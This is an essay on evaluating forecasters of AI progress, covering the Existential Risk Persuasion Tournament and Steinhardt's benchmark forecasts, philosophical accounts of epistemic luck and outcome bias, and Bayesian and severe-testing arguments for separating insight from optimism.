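# Judging forecasters of AI progress by their reasoning as well as their results

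## How forecasts of AI progress made in 2021 and 2022 turned out

Most forecasts of AI progress, whether from surveys of researchers, prediction markets or models that extend trends in computing power, concern events that are still years away, so nobody can yet say how good they were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's weaknesses. Two sets of forecasts from 2021 and 2022 are partial exceptions. One comes from a large tournament about threats to humanity, and the other from a contest on AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned. In both, AI mostly improved faster than participants expected, and people who had forecast faster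 progress looked better than people who had forecast slower progress.

### Scores, superforecasters and experts

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event, such as a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of 2024. Once the outcome is known, the question has resolved and anyone can score the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the system passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a rough benchmark for knowing nothing. A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because someone who gives events a 70% chance expects three in ten of them not to happen.

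The term "superforecaster" comes from accuracy scores of this kind. In a large geopolitical tournament, the Good Judgment Project, a team around the psychologist Philip Tetlock, outperformed the simple average of the crowd. It did so partly by moving its best performers into elite teams, according to *Forecasting Tournaments*, an overview in a psychology journal. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts, against 0.195 for those of regular participants, and says that about 1.5% of a self-selected pool earn the title. Superforecasters are therefore generalists selected for their past results on questions that ran for a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or where the price of gold would go. Domain experts qualify through publications or work in the field a question is about, and need not have made a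 scored forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, brought superforecasters and subject experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament asked them how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change was to kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it, by 2030, 2050 or 2100. It also asked dozens of shorter-range questions about topics such as AI test scores and spending on computing.

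The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. (The organisers' series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, has the two figures the other way round, but the breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risk generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.)

Karger described the format in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. Next the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the combined teams debated and revised again. Finally, each team read the other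 teams' forecasts and could update once more. At every stage participants wrote rationales for their forecasts, and these came to more than five million words. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection of the 45 shorter-range questions and could volunteer for more.

The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasion, and told applicants in *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* that they would compete on both. Prizes can't depend on accuracy when the answer won't be known until 2100, so the institute also tested bonuses for writing persuasive rationales and predicting other participants' forecasts well, as *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) explains. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that a typical respondent spent dozens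 of hours on the tournament.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views on long-run threats over four months of discussion. The organisers could not measure how much forecasts changed on the short-range questions, which now have answers, because too few people gave both an early and a late forecast. Karger called this a design flaw. The published short-range numbers are final forecasts, which people made after months of reading what the others wrote.

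### What the two groups had said about AI

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (presumably counting each target date as a separate question). Four of the AI results stand out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three concern tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level; and QuALITY, comprehension questions on long texts. The fourth concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The figures below are the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

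| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four actual outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they still put every one below 50%. If one treats each outcome as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, where lower is better. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

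The numbers also come from few people, because only 32 of the experts were AI specialists and most participants did not have to answer every short-range question.

### All 38 questions together

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate over the whole set of resolved questions. The most and least accurate participant groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Since the experts did better on the AI benchmarks, the superforecasters must have done better on other questions.

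Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile. Neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change in whatever the question measures and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did no better than either rule, despite spending dozens of hours and writing millions of words. The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and that predicting little change is usually right on such questions. That is a fair defence of the forecasters, but it also means that a good overall score in this tournament is weak evidence of insight into anything fast-moving, such as performance on MATH, where a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

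The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change" is weak, and it did not beat the extended trend.

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their long-run risk estimates, the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters was not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. This data therefore doesn't support trusting the experts on extinction because they were closer on the AI benchmarks. The next large batch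 of questions resolves in 2030.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Steinhardt's contest covers two of the same tests, MATH and MMLU, over a shorter range and with a much better record of one forecaster's reasons. In 2021 he paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a commercial prediction platform. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The other two benchmarks were a video-recognition test and a test of how well image classifiers withstand images altered to fool them.

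When the Hypermind crowd made its forecasts, the best system scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. The crowd expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found startlingly fast. By the June 2022 deadline the record was 50.3%, three years ahead of the crowd's schedule. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, set that record, and Google released the result on the day of the deadline. If Google had released it one day later, the record at the deadline would still have been around 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been judged too optimistic.

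The forecasts for the other benchmarks missed by less, and the errors went in both directions. MMLU reached 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%, and the video test reached 75.3% against a forecast of 73.0%. The adversarial image test reached 66.6%, below the crowd's forecast of 70.4%. Someone who guessed high on all four questions would have done well on three of them.

Poor incentives and a restrictive interface might explain some of this. The prize money was about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how widely a forecaster could spread the probabilities. Steinhardt doubted that these explained it all. He had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH record for 2026. Minerva's score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

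In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasons, and he reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The record on MATH by then was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the record on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th. Both were well within the range he had thought likely. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted too low a score on MMLU, although their forecasts closed about a month after he published his.

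He also ranked the tournament's two groups, though with less certainty, because they had forecast scores for 2024 and it was still 2023. In place of the actual scores, he used Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024. Under that forecast, there was a 25% chance on MATH and a 50% chance on MMLU that the score would exceed a level the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance of passing. For the AI experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. He placed the experts ahead, and the 2025 results support that ranking. He also offered a less flattering explanation for part of their lead. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave a 2024 MATH score above 55% at most a 5% chance. Minerva appeared at about that time, and the experts may simply have heard about it sooner, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than understanding why the scores were rising.

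Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could compare the causes he expected with the actual ones. For MATH he had pictured a gain of around 14 points in a year, mainly from three sources: better ways of choosing among many sampled answers, more mathematical training data, and better step-by-step reasoning. By his count, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 gained 18 points. He attributed 11 of them to GPT-4 being larger, better proportioned and trained on more data, and 8 to a round of training on worked solutions that had reached the correct answer. He subtracted one because the model had seen less specialised mathematics than Minerva. Steinhardt judged his own reasoning fairly generously, since most of these causes appeared somewhere on his list. But of his three main sources, only step-by-step reasoning contributed, and in a form he had not had in mind. His forecast was good, and his explanation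 was about half right. His explanation was better for MMLU, where he had correctly expected general improvement in language models to drive the score.

The tournament's experts left no such clear comparison, and it is unclear what their higher numbers reflected. Readers who discussed *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about powerful AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People from that background might have expected rapid progress because they had studied AI closely. They might equally have arrived expecting it and given high numbers to any question about AI. Either way, they would have come out ahead of the superforecasters by 2025, so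 the results alone don't show whether they understood AI better.

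## What it means for a forecast to be right by luck

Philosophers call being right by accident "epistemic luck." In the simplest case, a card player correctly guesses the top card of a shuffled deck without knowing what it is. Harder cases involve people who had good reasons for their beliefs, and these are closer to forecasting.

### Gettier's cases and the safety condition

Until 1963 most philosophers held that a person knows something if the belief is true and the person has good grounds for it. Edmund Gettier, an American philosopher, then published two counterexamples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells. In one, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, which follows logically. Jones has sold the Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.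 In the other, Smith sees a rival for a job count ten coins and overhears the boss say the rival will be hired, so Smith believes that whoever gets the job has ten coins. Smith gets the job instead, and happens to have ten coins too. Both beliefs are true and well supported, but almost nobody thinks Smith knew either of them.

In 1992, Mylan Engel distinguished "evidential" luck, which is luck in having the evidence, from "veritic" luck, which is luck in the belief being true given the evidence. He argued that only veritic luck rules out knowledge. If a bank robber's mask slips and the teller recognises the bank's president, the teller is lucky to have seen the face, but given what the teller saw, it is no accident that the teller is right about who the robber is. If some of the tournament's experts were ahead on MATH because they had heard about Minerva sooner, their luck was also evidential.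 It gave them an advantage over the superforecasters, but their forecasts still rested on good evidence.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard turned Engel's idea into a test of how easily things could have gone otherwise. Pritchard (2015) points out in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* that luck isn't the same as long odds. Someone who loses a lottery came close to winning, since only a few coloured balls had to fall differently, but someone who bets at similar odds on Pritchard to win the Olympic 100 metres never comes close. Pritchard therefore calls a belief safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief on the same basis, and he holds that knowledge requires safety. In his example, a farmer sees a sheep-shaped dog and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog, but it could easily have wandered off, and the farmer would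 still have believed that there was a sheep in the field.

Pritchard treats a true belief as lucky if the same basis could easily have produced a false one, even about something else. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether a mathematical statement is true, and gets it right. The statement could never have been false, so neither could the belief. The method is still hopeless, because the coin could easily have led the person to believe some other statement that is false.

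### Carrying the idea over to probabilities

A forecast is right by luck when it scores well in a way that the forecaster's reasons don't explain. A forecast of 70% is neither true nor false, because it allows for both outcomes. Instead of asking whether it was true, one can ask whether it gave a high probability to what happened, compared with other people's forecasts on the same question. Instead of asking whether it was safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, one can ask whether forecasts made on the same basis would usually score well, both on other questions and in the other ways that this question might easily have turned out. A forecaster whose 70% events happen about seven times in ten passes this second test.

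A single forecast's score can mislead. Suppose the evidence in 2022 supported a 30% chance that AI would pass a certain test by 2025. A careful forecaster says 30% and an enthusiast says 80%. If AI passes, the careful forecaster's Brier score is 0.49 and the enthusiast's is 0.04, where lower is better. If AI fails, the scores are 0.09 and 0.64. Given the 30% chance, the careful forecaster's expected score is 0.21 and the enthusiast's is 0.46, so the careful method is better. The enthusiast will still get the better score by luck three times in ten. Real cases are hard to judge because nobody ever observes the probability that the evidence supported.

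A well-reasoned forecast can also come close to being wrong because of timing. Minerva's result came out on the day of Steinhardt's deadline, so anyone who had expected a MATH record near 50% by then would have been right by a single day, however good their reasons. Pritchard discusses a similar case, in which someone correctly judges that a glass of water is pure, but a bystander would have poisoned it if she hadn't narrowly won a lottery. In his view, the drinker doesn't know the water is pure, because the belief could so easily have been false, but still deserves credit, because the drinker's own abilities led to the right answer. It seems fair to treat a well-reasoned forecast that only just met its deadline the same way.

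### Unlikely events and lucky reasons

It is easy to confuse being right by luck with an unlikely event happening. If a forecaster gives something a 10% chance and it happens, the forecaster scores badly, but there may have been nothing wrong with the reasoning. The unlikelihood belongs to the event. In Gettier's cases the luck lies in the link between the reasons and the result, and that link can fail in several ways. (The AI examples from here to the end of the hard cases are invented, except where they name Steinhardt.)

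A correct forecast can rest on a false reason. For example, someone might expect AI to pass a programming exam by 2025 because of a rumour that one lab has doubled its staff. The rumour is wrong, but AI passes anyway. "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?" (Gettier, 1963) describes a similar case, in which Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith believes this only because he has evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones doesn't own one, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true.

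A forecaster's reason can also be true but play no part in the outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, Pete expects a match to light because matches of that brand have always lit. His is the first defective one, but a burst of radiation lights it just as he strikes it. Pete's evidence was true, but it doesn't explain the flame. Likewise, a forecaster might expect AI models to score higher on an exam because companies are spending more on chips. Spending does rise, but the score jumps because the exam questions have leaked into the models' training text.

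A forecast can also come true by a route the forecaster did not name. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a man at work believes his front door is locked because he remembers locking it. Since then, his wife has come home, unlocked it, and happened to lock it again when she left, which she often forgets to do. Similarly, a forecaster might expect a larger model to pass the exam, but a model of the old size passes it after a new kind of training.

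How much luck a correct forecast involves depends on how general the forecaster's reason was. If a model passes a test by an unexpected method, a forecaster who predicted the pass but wrote that only a larger model could do it was lucky. A forecaster who wrote that several rich companies were trying several methods, and that one of them would probably work, was not lucky, because that reason covers methods nobody had yet thought of. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH falls in between. He correctly expected gains from several sources, but most came from sources he had ranked low or pictured differently.

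### Reasons and results together

A forecaster's reasoning can be good or bad, and the forecast can turn out right or wrong, so there are four combinations. Every forecaster in the table gives an 80% chance that AI will score at least 80% on a certain chemistry exam by the end of 2025.

| Reasons for the 80% forecast | AI reaches the score | AI does not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Good: scores have risen steadily with the size of models, and two labs are already training larger ones | Right for good reasons | Unlucky: both labs finish late, and the first model to reach the score comes out in January 2026 |
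| Poor: a chief executive sounded confident in an interview | Right by luck | Wrong, as the reasons deserved |

A ranking by score gives the same rank to the forecaster who reasoned well and lost as to the one who relied on the interview. When AI progress is fast, the unlucky forecaster is more likely to be someone who gave a low number. Someone who carefully studied the evidence available in 2021 and gave a 10% chance of a jump to 50% on MATH within a year would get the same score whether they had read that evidence correctly or missed something in it.

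### Three hard cases

Someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief but not knowledge. Similarly, a person who predicts an AI breakthrough every year and is eventually right has succeeded by luck, because the same habit would have produced false forecasts in the years before. A stopped clock is right only twice a day, but someone who always forecasts high can be right on question after question throughout a period of fast progress, and during that period the habit looks very much like skill.

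Suppose a forecaster writes that AI will pass a test by 2025 because quantum computers will have arrived. AI passes, but the quantum computers don't arrive. The forecaster was clearly lucky, but Pritchard's condition can fail to detect this. If progress was so strong that AI would have passed in almost any course of events, the forecast could not easily have been wrong. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta raised this objection in 2007 with a modified version of Gettier's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. In their version, Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Brown has no musical talent, so the belief could not easily have been false, but Smith knows nothing about Brown's music and is right by accident.

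Pritchard's wider version of safety does better here, since it counts other false beliefs formed on the same basis. The forecaster's faith in quantum computers would probably have led to other predictions, for instance about code-breaking, and those would have failed. Pritchard also concedes that safety is not the whole of knowledge. He imagines a demon who changes the facts to fit whatever a person believes. The person's beliefs could not easily be false, but the person deserves no credit for them. An optimist in a period of very strong progress is in a similar position, which is a good reason to define luck for forecasters by what their reasons account for, and not only by how easily they could have been wrong. (Forecasters who are reliable but cannot say why present the opposite problem.)

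The remaining case is a forecaster who names the right cause but gets its size wrong. The philosopher Peter Klein has argued that a belief based on a false detail can still be knowledge. In his example, someone believes they have an appointment on Monday because their secretary told them so on Friday. The secretary actually told them on Thursday, but the day they were told makes no difference. Other philosophers dispute the example, arguing that the person also truly believes the secretary told them at some point, and that this belief is sufficient. On either view, the mistake about the day doesn't stop the person from knowing about the appointment.

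A forecast that contains a mistake is right by luck if correcting the mistake would make the prediction wrong. Suppose someone expects spending on training to grow tenfold and a score to rise by 20 points as a result, which assumes about 6 points for each doubling. If spending grows eightfold and the score rises by 18, the mistake matters little, because correcting it would only change the forecast from 20 points to 18. If spending only doubles and the score still rises by 20, correcting the spending figure would have cut the forecast to 6 points. The forecaster was right that spending would raise the score, but got the size of the rise right by luck, because overestimating spending cancelled out underestimating the effect of each doubling.

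### Outcome bias

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the reasoning behind it separately. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). They gave their subjects all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities, and varied the outcome.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all such pairs, successes averaged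 0.70 points higher than failures. The students rated the success higher in 44% of pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they still rated the successes significantly higher. Four students said that outcomes had not influenced them, but all four also rated successes higher.

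The second experiment, with 41 students, tested one explanation, that a good outcome draws attention to the arguments in favour of a decision. Baron and Hershey found some evidence of this for doctors' decisions to operate, but none for the other decisions. The third experiment used gambles with money, where nobody could suspect hidden information. One man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated even the choice of the safe $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

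The fourth experiment, with 29 subjects, addressed the possibility that people use "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly. Baron and Hershey dropped the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. The effect remained but was small, about 3 points on the 60-point scale. It also extended to predictions of the doctor's future competence.

The fifth experiment comes closest to judging forecasters. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a fellow student drawing cards for both of them, where each would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version the fellow student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one, and either won both times or lost both times. After two wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let this person choose for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more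 willing and 12 less. But a red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it and a black card is a reason to switch, so the subjects put more trust in the person who had reasoned worse.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 participants, each of whom rated only one version of any case, and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings. Outcomes probably affect how people judge rationales about AI too. A reader who knows that MATH scores rose sharply will tend to find the optimistic rationales of 2022 better argued than they seemed at the time.

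### Why a failed prediction still counts for something

It would be a mistake to conclude that outcomes say nothing about reasoning. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, argues that a failed prediction is usually some evidence that it was unreasonable to make it. His example is a fictional basketball star who must choose between Cleveland and Miami. A well-informed fan weighs the evidence and expects Cleveland, and the player picks Miami. The fan can say that the evidence was misleading. Bronfman replies with an argument in three premises:

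1. Before the outcome, someone unsure what the evidence supports should be more confident of Cleveland on the assumption that the evidence favours Cleveland than on the assumption that it doesn't.
2. In general, if an event is more to be expected when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, then the event is evidence for the hypothesis.
3. There is no special reason to exempt hypotheses about what it was reasonable to believe.

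It follows that the choice of Miami is some evidence against the fan's reading of the evidence.

Bronfman supports the first premise by comparing good reasoning to an expert. Suppose an expert lawyer and a layman have read the same documents. The layman should be more confident that a ruling is lawful on the assumption that the lawyer thinks so, and ideal reasoning deserves at least as much deference. Bronfman also answers a possible objection, that people should consider only the evidence itself and never opinions about what it supports. The example is someone who has taken a drug many times and, in 99% of those trials, reasoned absurdly without noticing. If they learn that someone has slipped them the drug again, they should become less confident in their latest conclusions, even if their reasoning was in fact perfect.

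He does allow exceptions. For example, passengers on a sinking ship might all have the same evidence about whether the liferaft will reach the shore. If the evidence favours the raft, more of them will climb in, which makes the raft slightly less likely to arrive. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe could work this way if good evidence of danger leads people to prevent the catastrophe, though forecasts of test scores mostly don't.

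The second premise is close to a standard rule of probability. Fever is more common with flu than without it, so a fever is evidence of flu. Most objections are to the third premise, and the most natural is that good evidence sometimes misleads. Bronfman compares this to drawing one of two coins, one fair and one with two heads, and tossing ten heads in a row. A fair coin can do that, and someone who was nearly certain that the coin was fair might reasonably still think so, but the ten heads are evidence against it. He also imagines two people who claim to be experts, only one of whom is. If one keeps predicting correctly while the other does no better than chance, it gradually becomes clear who the expert is, so even the first prediction on which they differ must be slight evidence. In response to the complaint that it is unfair to criticise people using information they lacked, he suggests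 that critics admit they might well have reasoned the same way themselves.

Baron and Hershey's results are compatible with this argument. They had told their subjects that the risk was 8%, so the patient's death could not show that the risk was really higher. Forecasters of AI progress aren't told the right probability and have to judge what messy evidence supports. In such cases, Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, an outcome may show that the person being judged had evidence the judge didn't know about, as an expert who had already heard of Minerva would have. Or it may show that the evidence both of them had supported the outcome more strongly than the judge thought. Hedden doubts the objection that an ideal reasoner would already know what the evidence supports, and adds that ordinary people, who often don't know, should learn from outcomes in any case. He does not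 defend every judgment made in hindsight, since people may revise their opinions too far or to protect their self-esteem.

The argument seems right, but it is modest. Bronfman does not try to measure how strong the evidence is, and a real case suggests that such evidence is usually weak. Before AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the tournament's experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The result favours the experts' figure by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1, so someone who was evenly split over which figure was the better reading of the 2022 evidence should now be about 79% confident in the experts'. But the same result favours a figure of 50% over the experts' by nearly 6 to 1, and a figure of 99% by more than 11 to 1. A single success always counts most for whoever gave the highest number, even if they had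 no reason for it. How far it should change anyone's mind therefore depends on how plausible each figure was beforehand, which is a judgment about the reasons for it.

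## Why a run of fast progress cannot separate insight from optimism

One success is weak evidence of good reasoning. When a group of forecasters beats its rivals on question after question, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the group would have won without any insight. In a fast period, a stretch of years in which AI improves faster than most forecasters expected, it might have won nearly every time just by forecasting high. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, shows how weak the evidence from such a record would then be, and which other questions would provide stronger evidence.

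### A worked example

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose one group of forecasters expected faster AI progress than a rival group did, and that there are only two possible explanations. Under hypothesis M, for "model", the group has a working model of what drives AI. Its rationales name a mechanism, which is that companies will train ever larger models on ever more text, and this really is behind most of the progress. Under hypothesis O, for "optimism", the group leans high on everything and would have done so whatever reasons it wrote down. Someone with no other information starts at even odds, 1 to 1, which gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. Bayes' rule then gives:

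new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if M is true ÷ probability of the evidence if O is true)

Statisticians call the part in brackets a Bayes factor. A factor above 1 favours M, and one below 1 favours O. The example also treats the questions as independent, which means that under either hypothesis, getting one right makes the group no more likely to get another right. The factors for separate questions therefore multiply.

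The group first beats its rivals on nine of ten benchmark questions. In a fast period, a group with a working model would win about 90% of these, and so would a group that tends to forecast high. Each win therefore multiplies the odds between these two explanations by 0.9/0.9, and each loss multiplies them by 0.1/0.1. Both ratios equal 1, so the odds stay even however many questions the group wins.

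Next, the forecasters answer five questions about drivers, the measurable quantities on which the mechanism depends, such as the cost of the largest training run. They give a range for each, so guessing too high is as bad as guessing too low. A group with a working model gets 80% of these right, and a group that leans high gets 50%. Each success therefore multiplies the odds that the forecasters have a working model, rather than a tendency to lean high, by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Four successes and one failure multiply the odds by 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 2.6.

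On the last five questions, the mechanism implies slow progress while optimism implies fast progress. For example, one might ask how many robots households will buy, since there is less training data for robots than there is text. A group with a working model forecasts low and is right 70% of the time, while a group that leans high forecasts high and is right 20% of the time. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that a group has a working model, rather than a high lean, by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Four correct forecasts out of five multiply the odds by 3.5⁴ × 0.375, or about 56, and one correct forecast out of five multiplies them by 3.5 × 0.375⁴, or about 0.07.

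The last two rows of the table are alternative results, and both start from the 72% that the driver questions produced.

| Questions | Success rate if M is true | Success rate if O is true | Successes | Odds multiply by | Probability of M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmark questions | 90% | 90% | 9 | 1 | 50% |
| Five driver questions | 80% | 50% | 4 | 2.6 | 72% |
| Five slow-progress questions | 70% | 20% | 4 | 56 | 99% |
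| The same five, if the group does badly | 70% | 20% | 1 | 0.07 | 15% |

Evidence can favour one hypothesis over another only where their predictions differ. The benchmark questions, which make a group famous, did not change the probability of M, while five questions about robots and similar topics moved it to 99% or 15%. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, notes that this is true of Bayesian reasoning in general. If two hypotheses both entail a piece of evidence, it can't favour either, and anyone who still prefers one must have preferred it beforehand.

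The benchmark questions may even favour the optimists slightly. In a fast period, a group that always forecasts high should win more often than a group that sometimes has reasons to forecast low. If optimists win 95% of the time and a group with a working model wins 90%, ten wins out of ten multiply the odds that a group has a working model by about 0.58, which lowers the probability from 50% to 37%. In a slow period the same ten questions would have helped tell the two apart, because a group that leaned high would have lost most of them.

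The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the group got four of the slow-progress questions right because a shortage of electric motors held back four kinds of robot, those four successes should count as one. One success and one failure multiply the odds by about 1.3 (3.5 × 0.375) instead of 56, so the probability of M ends at 77% instead of 99%. Questions about AI often have common causes, so twenty resolved questions may contain only a handful of separate tests.

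The example also counts only successes and failures. Someone who could see the forecasts would learn something sooner, because a group that gave a low forecast for robots isn't optimistic about everything, even if that forecast turns out to be wrong.

### Severe tests

Mayo criticizes Bayesian statistics, but her own account of evidence leads to a similar conclusion about the benchmark questions. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, holds that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed it if it were false. If O is the only way for M to be false, one can calculate that probability for the invented group. A group that merely leaned high would get fewer than nine of the ten benchmark questions right only 26% of the time, so M has passed a weak test. The same group would get fewer than four driver questions right 81%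 of the time, and fewer than four slow-progress questions right more than 99% of the time.

M and O could both be false, though. One of Mayo's two complaints about Bayes factor tests is that the hypotheses they compare need not cover all the possibilities, so the better of the two may still be a bad one. In an example she borrows, a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black". But it does nothing to rule out 30% or 60%.

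The same thing can happen with forecasters. Suppose a third kind of group follows a rule of thumb, forecasting high on software and low on machinery, without knowing why it works. It would do as well as a group with a working model on the benchmark and slow-progress questions, but no better than the optimists on the driver questions. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely and a group gets four out of five on both the driver and slow-progress questions, the probability of M ends at 72%, not 99%. The slow-progress questions rule out plain optimism, but only the driver questions count against the rule of thumb.

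The swan example comes from *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022), which defends the Bayesian approach. The paper argues that Mayo's account neglects how specific a prediction is and which rival claims it is up against. It illustrates specificity with two weather forecasts taken from the psychologist Paul Meehl. The first is that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and the second is that it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days, of which 4,060 fit the first forecast and one fits the second. The rationale "AI will keep improving" resembles the first forecast, since almost anything that happens in a fast period fits it. A rationale that implies maths scores will rise by 10 to 20 points a year while robot sales hardly change is much easier to refute, and so deserves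 more credit if it turns out right.

Mayo and the Bayesians also disagree about whether it matters how someone chose the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that compared many kinds of infant training, such as nursing and weaning, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, so some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. Suppose an admirer of the invented group looks through fifty resolved slow-progress questions and presents four that the group got right. Those four multiply the odds in favour of M by 3.5⁴, or about 150. But an optimistic group should also get about ten of the fifty right, which would give the admirer plenty to choose from. Mayo objects that the Bayes factor is the same whether the admirer picked the questions before or after seeing the answers.

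A Bayesian can reply that the evidence includes the fact that an admirer selected the successes. An admirer who is free to choose will almost certainly find four successes among fifty questions under either hypothesis, so the true Bayes factor is about 1. That seems right, but it helps only readers who know about the selection. In practice, both sides need someone to list the questions before looking at the answers, or to count every question.

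### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Nobody can adjust a written forecast to fit what happened. The philosopher Patrick Maher devised a thought experiment to show why this matters (also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another announces all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out as announced. Most people would trust only the second person. Maher's explanation is that this person probably has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹.

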